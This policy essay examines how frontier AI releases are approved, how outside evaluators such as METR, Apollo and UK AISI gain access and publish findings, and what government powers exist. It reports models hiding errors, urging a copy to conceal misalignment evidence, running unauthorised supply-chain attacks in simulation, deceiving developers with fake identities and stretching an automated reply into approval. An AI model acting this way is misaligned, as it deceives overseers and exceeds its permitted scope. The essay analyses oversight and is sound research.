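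Executives' speed and knowledge are good reasons to let them stop a launch alone, but much weaker reasons to let them approve one alone. Nearly all releases can wait a few days for a second approval. A company could therefore let either the chief executive or the safety committee stop a launch, but require both to approve it. The chief executive would still be responsible for every launch, because none could happen without their approval.

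A committee with no stake in the company might be too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely for a useful medicine that arrived a year late. Requiring it to explain each refusal in writing and set a date to reconsider it would limit that problem. The committee would also need its own staff and direct access to the test teams, or it would be approving releases based on whatever the executives chose to show it.

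## What outside evaluators can see, publish and stop

An outside evaluator can give a safety committee and the public evidence that doesn't come from the executives who want to launch. How much anyone can rely on it depends on who chose and paid the evaluator, when the work began, what the evaluator could inspect, whom they could interview, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to act on a bad finding. An evaluator can be independent in only some of these respects.

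An evaluation can have independent funding while the developer controls nearly everything else about it. Suppose a charitable foundation pays five researchers to test a new model. The developer picks them from a list of twelve, gives them the finished model for a week, lets them speak to three engineers, and may remove confidential material from their report. The researchers find that the model hides its mistakes. The developer removes the transcripts that show this and launches the model on schedule.

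### Limits of testing the finished model

The easiest arrangement for a developer is to let outsiders test the finished model through the interface that customers use. Outsiders can then see what customers will get, but they usually can't read the model's full reasoning, turn off its safeguards or compare it with earlier versions. Developers have often allowed somewhat more. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it gave METR the full written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

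METR thinks that even with that access, an evaluator can't use an ordinary pre-release test to check whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. In June 2026 METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. If a later model cheated much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its cheating.

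Suppose a developer's monitors catch a model lying in 40 test conversations in March. Engineers train it on those conversations, and in June an outside tester finds no lies. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to be honest only in conversations like those 40. A tester with only the June model would see the same clean result either way. A tester who also had the March checkpoint and the training records could write conversations unlike the original 40 and try them on both versions. If the June model lies as often as the March one in the new conversations, the training mostly taught it not to lie in conversations like the original 40.

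Some of the most useful evidence also appears during training. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An outsider who examined Sol only after training might never have learned of the notes.

### Who chooses and pays

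Experts have questioned the independence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers because the companies choose them, NDTV reports. METR has gone further than most to keep its funding separate. It accepts free access and tokens from developers but takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It can afford to refuse them because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

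But access can influence an evaluator much as money can. An evaluator that offends a developer may not get to test the next model before its release. METR lists 15 reports on tests of particular models since 2023, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. METR has depended on the companies' cooperation to test the leading American models.

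METR has published unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the broadest access it has offered any evaluator. This counts against the idea that METR has to flatter developers to keep working with them, though one case doesn't show that evaluators can always criticize developers without losing access.

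Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI appointed it as one of four outside assessors in November, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the critic Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping OpenAI debug its models may well make them safer, but the public shouldn't treat that work as an audit.

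Developers have a legitimate security reason to screen evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer could address this concern by letting an outside body choose the evaluators and vetoing a candidate only for a stated security reason or conflict of interest.

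### METR and Redwood's three weeks inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with some of the access its employees have. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems.

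OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Unless evaluators can do this, readers can't tell whether a summary is short because little went wrong or because OpenAI removed the worst part. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

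A limited pilot was a reasonable start, since two researchers with access to internal code could find faults that thousands of customers could not. Testing on site also gave OpenAI a chance to strengthen its monitoring before any wider disclosure. That is a good reason to delay publishing details that an agent or attacker could exploit, but a much weaker reason to hide that anything was redacted.

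### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. METR is in the highest of three tiers. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for what it calls a first phase of embedded assessments, which focuses on models in training and internal use. The table compares these arrangements with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra.

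| Evaluator | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed. Evaluators can dispute redactions in public |
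| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Early-stage work on model evaluations, attacks on safeguards and alignment | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
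| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety cases | Own report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, including during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
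| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra before release, with its cyber classifiers switched off | Publishes its own results |

Anthropic's tiers differ most in what an evaluator may publish. SecureBio could find a serious fault in the weapons chapter and still need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review. But chemical and biological weapons are among the most serious dangers in Anthropic's policy, so it is odd to leave their review at the lowest tier.

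OpenAI's agreements cover more organisations but give each a narrower subject to examine. METR's agreement may be the most valuable, because METR can set its own priorities within the largest training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges the work is less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

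### What evaluators may publish

A developer's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence about risk. For instance, the exact rewards used in training might show whether a model raised its score by hiding its errors, but they might also help a rival copy the model. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared such secrets would leak, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

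Nondisclosure agreements can restrict conclusions as well as evidence. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it didn't change any conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

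METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also depended on companies' consent. Participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI. Each company received a private report, approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one, and could withdraw at any time. These terms probably persuaded cautious companies to join, but they also made it easy for a company with something to hide to withdraw.

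Transluce, a non-profit research lab, negotiated better terms in one respect. It has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined, how the refusals affected its conclusions, and whether redactions did too. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst behaviour occurs in one of them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

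Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish a claim from an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week during training. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of published reports, but it also means Apollo needs good access to records, because otherwise the engineer's account may be the only evidence.

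OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It may still withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and these will sometimes apply to unfavourable information. Apollo can publish its own conclusions but may not be able to show readers all the evidence for them. METR's October investigation at Anthropic had the same problem.

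### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

In September, after Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". When the agreements came out in November, Transluce described its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, none could read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. This would presumably make employees hesitate to report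 anything awkward.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

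This is a fair defence of the programme as a first step, but it doesn't justify falling short of the promise. OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know whether its own employees can read Slack and speak to colleagues without permission. Anthropic had also announced much broader access for METR a month earlier. Mowshowitz is probably right to welcome the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose four credible partners, and to insist that they fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details.

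### When access becomes evidence

An evaluator with full access may still learn very little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The evaluator also needs to ask a question that can be answered from the records, have enough time to answer it, and be willing to report an answer the developer dislikes.

Apollo's assessment begins with four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are useful because evidence could disprove any of them. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third. But Apollo will have to define "subversion" carefully, because according to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported before Sol's release already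 included attempts by a model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Outside evaluators can also be short of time and people. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating. Their access went far beyond what an ordinary test allows, but there was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

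UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

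Whether six evaluators are enough depends on how common serious faults are and who chooses what the evaluators check. Suppose a developer runs 400 training experiments in a month, and one evaluator needs two working days to check each experiment properly. Six evaluators with 20 working days each can check 60. If 20 of the 400 experiments have a serious fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one experiment has a serious fault, the chance of finding it is 15%. Neither figure applies if the developer chooses the 60, because it could choose experiments without serious faults.

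Six evaluators could therefore find a widespread problem if they can pick their own sample, but they would probably miss a rare one. Rare failures matter because a single agent with the wrong permissions can do serious damage. Krell's worry is justified for rare failures, and it applies even more strongly to OpenAI's assessors, who work within limits the company has agreed in advance.

Access still matters despite Brookings' point, because some kinds of evidence require it. For example, nobody can check whether training hid a fault without seeing the training records. But a developer shouldn't get credit for openness until evaluators have used that access to test claims that could have turned out false.

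### What AISI found in Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation with no connection to live systems. AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope and watched whether it attacked anything outside that scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a software supply chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

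Astra often asked for permission before these attacks and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. In some of those cases, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2%, but not the attacks Astra carried out under the rewritten instructions.

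According to AISI, the main limitation of the results is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still thinks the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

The result matters partly because someone who had seen only OpenAI's own bait test would have concluded that this danger had nearly disappeared. In that test, Sol often attacked an off-limits system that OpenAI had planted as bait, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an unauthorised attack. The two tests measure different things, and a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning to respect limits in general.

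AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI probably knew the main finding much earlier. By 8 September the security company Socket was discussing AISI's evaluation, alongside figures from OpenAI's system card, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It is less clear whether OpenAI had the final figure of 29.2% on launch day. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The warning was correct but would have been more useful at launch, six days earlier.

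If OpenAI did know, it could still defend the launch, because AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block hacking, and customers get Astra with them on. The defence would be much stronger if AISI had repeated the simulation with the classifiers running and found that they stopped the attacks. AISI thought that sandboxing and monitoring might also be needed, and warned that both could become less reliable as models improve. If OpenAI did not know, it released Astra before an evaluator it had invited had reported a serious problem.

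The public again had to wait for AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for about two weeks and GPT-6 Astra for almost three months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

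AISI ran its test without human defenders and with some standard protections off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test shows a large gain in ability, but not that the released models are unsafe. The result would still have been useful before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### No outside evaluator has a veto

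No published arrangement with Anthropic or OpenAI lets an outside evaluator stop a release, and UK AISI can't stop one either. Its American counterpart also began testing under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Evaluators can persuade a company, warn its board or embarrass it publicly, but the company can still release the model.

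Transluce has the most direct route to someone who could stop a release, because it can take a concern to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has that power. But its first six weeks of work cover the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, not whether a particular model should launch. That work was due to start in early December, after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

Evaluators have some influence over companies but no veto. OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, and METR's investigation may have contributed to Anthropic's decision about its research threshold. But in each case the company chose how to respond.

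Giving every evaluator an unconditional veto would be a mistake. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak grew from minutes to several hours. An evaluator who could block any model with a known jailbreak would have blocked all of these systems, including those that were much harder to break. Evaluators can also be wrong, and a small non-profit has no obvious right to decide what millions of people may use.

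A limited power to delay would avoid most of these problems. An evaluator who found a serious fault could delay a launch for ten working days, once per model. During that time the developer would have to answer in writing, and a body without a financial interest in the launch would decide whether the answer was good enough. The evaluator's main finding would be published by the time the model was released, with only the dangerous details removed. If OpenAI had agreed to this for Astra, it would have had to explain the simulated supply-chain attacks before the launch, and its customers would have known about them from the first day.

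## When governments can block a release

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can forbid a release and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. Few governments have claimed this power over frontier models. Most laws on advanced AI require developers to test their models and report the results, but leave the decision to release with the company.

Governments can use four legal powers. They can require approval before release, so a developer may not launch a model until an official agrees. They can require the developer to test the model and report the results, without making it wait for a response before launching. They can audit the developer's reports, either themselves or through licensed outsiders. They can also remove a model from the market after launch.

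Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A law that requires approval would block the release until the regulator was satisfied, while a law that requires only a report would let the developer publish the finding and release the model the same day. An auditor could expose a developer that left the finding out of its report. A removal order could cut off access later, but anyone who had already copied the instructions would still have them.

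| Regime | Approval before release | Duty to assess and report | Audit | Removal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | The European Commission can evaluate models itself | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | No mandatory outside audit | No specific power |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No; the order rules it out | Voluntary | Voluntary access for the government | None in the order, but the government has used export controls |
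| White House Accord of September 2026 | No | Voluntary | Voluntary, by an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes, for many services open to the public | Yes | Providers must cooperate with inspections | Yes |

### What the EU requires before a model is marketed

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but they don't require developers to get permission before launch.

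The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs must define levels of risk in measurable terms, allow a safety margin, and decide whether the risk from its model is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release, before it goes ahead with developing, marketing or using the model. This process has all five parts of a release gate, but the developer writes the condition and judges whether the model meets it.

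The developer then has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail, and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch.

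The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. That exception would be hard to use for a model clearly more capable than its predecessor. A developer can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable, since few people can test a model's knowledge of weapons. But a developer could make the search fail by offering so little time or such strict secrecy that good evaluators decline.

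Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a strong reason to prepare a convincing safety argument before launch, even though nobody has to accept it in advance.

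The Act is much weaker on what happens before a model reaches the market, because it excludes research, testing and development at that stage. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model in an internal test, so these rules would be hard to apply to it. A developer can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did when it came out, and try to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

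### What the state laws leave out

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

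SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which can make a voluntary condition for release legally binding. The law doesn't forbid the release of an unsafe model, but if a company promises in its framework not to launch a model until certain safeguards work, and launches without them, California can seek a penalty.

That mechanism works best against the companies that make the clearest promises. A court could easily tell whether a developer broke a rule requiring five chemists to fail for three weeks, but would struggle with a rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company could treat as a minor cost if waiting another month would lose it $200 million in revenue.

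California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York legislators passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53.

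The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois' SB 315 and the other two bills as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Transparency gives outsiders more to criticize, but a company can comply fully by disclosing that its model is dangerous.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. A certificate would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Certification would be optional, so it wouldn't stop an uncertified developer from releasing a model. Certifiers would also compete for business from the companies they judge, and a lenient certifier might attract the most.

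### Federal testing without a veto

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center access to their models before public release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024. By the time of the new agreements, the Center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). The agreements are voluntary, and the Center can't stop a launch.

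The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still develops useful tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Even when models recognised that a question had both uses, they usually answered it. But Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the Center gets only $10 million a year, had no permanent head in November 2026, and had stopped publishing its findings. Former officials said that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and critics fear that politics could affect the results.

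President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate review for models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government select those partners together.

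An earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no separate wait before a public launch. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out, although some officials had described the plan as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs.

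The administration finalised the details in August but didn't publish them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know which models count, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret in September. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what to look for. But that doesn't justify hiding what happens after a bad result, or how a small company can find out whether the process applies to it.

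The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it creates. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to suspend Fable 5, a model it had neither approved nor rejected beforehand. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that this episode, and an apparent government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, amount to a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows. "Licensing" may be too strong, because companies still release most models without a permit. But they now have reason to fear that refusing a voluntary review could lead to a compulsory order.

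Governments can also test a public product without asking the developer. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the products. Its findings could embarrass the companies, but millions of people were already using the models.

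Britain's AI Security Institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. In September 2026 it was at risk of losing access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so any loss of access to OpenAI's models was not permanent. But a tester that needs the developer's consent can't be sure of access to the model that most needs testing.

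### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

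This covers both training and release, and it includes models that access computer systems in unintended ways, which fits the incidents of that summer. But the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't require a company to hold back a model after a bad audit. The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but it could in principle allow the launch while engineers work on them.

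The Accord has had some effect. OpenAI said that its November agreements with four outside assessors supported its commitments under the Accord, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators before it signed, so the Accord probably reinforced that decision more than it caused it. The signatories also left room for legislation, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

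### China's approval before public launch

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a provider can't openly launch a chatbot until the regulator accepts its filing. The regulator can also order a provider to suspend a service.

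The tests have numerical pass marks. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The provider also tests the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, kept these marks.

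A model can therefore answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. With its results on SecureBio's biology requests, GPT-6 Astra would have failed the first test and narrowly passed the second, though those requests were about very different dangers.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as accuracy in medicine. The first group includes content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism. A general passage in the 2024 document also urges providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

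The Chinese system thus gives the government strong power to block a release, but it was built mostly for other dangers. A model could pass every test and still be able to break into a power company, because the tests examine its written answers to questions, not what it can do with tools. The rules also don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. But many Chinese companies have put models through the process, which shows that a government can require numerical results before launch without stopping its industry.

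### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can act where no regulator has a veto, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", IT Pro reports. The state is asking for civil penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices.

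Liability has some advantages over a release gate. Legislators don't have to predict which test will matter, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no evaluator has seen. A future injunction could also work as a gate, for example by forbidding OpenAI from running certain tests until it proves that they can't reach the internet.

But the case began four months after the attack, and a ruling could take years. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A court's judgment would come much too late for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

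### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's ceiling

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei argued that governments should test frontier models as they test cars, airplanes and drugs, and that the release of unsafe ones should be "blocked or reversed". On 30 November he set out five principles for federal legislation, which would also cover what happens inside companies.

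One proposal is that companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. They would disclose serious incidents to the public, but could limit the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators. A second proposal is mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed third parties, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The government could then block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process.

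The third principle would legally require embedded evaluators. The fourth is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used to help improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

The fifth principle would tie the pace of development to progress in safety. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy a model above a set capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, with an agency setting the levels, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

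He would also let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. That is the opposite of SB 813's approach, and better for frontier models. A company protected from lawsuits by a certificate would have little reason to look for dangers the certifier had missed.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours with a plan to limit how far AI may surpass humans and raise that limit in stages. A developer would have to prove its safeguards for one tier of capability before moving to the next. The plan closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle. The main difference is that Altman and Brockman leave open how the limit would be enforced. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back products might face challenges under competition law, a problem that a statute could avoid.

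### Too much government power, or too little

Some opponents think Amodei would give officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that large companies would shape the rules to keep out small ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The worry about abuse is serious, because a government that can switch off any model could use that power against a company that has offended it.

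The US government already has some power to block releases, with few limits on its use, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. A statute could restrain officials as well as companies by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court. The burden on small companies depends on the threshold. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which exempts nearly all start-ups.

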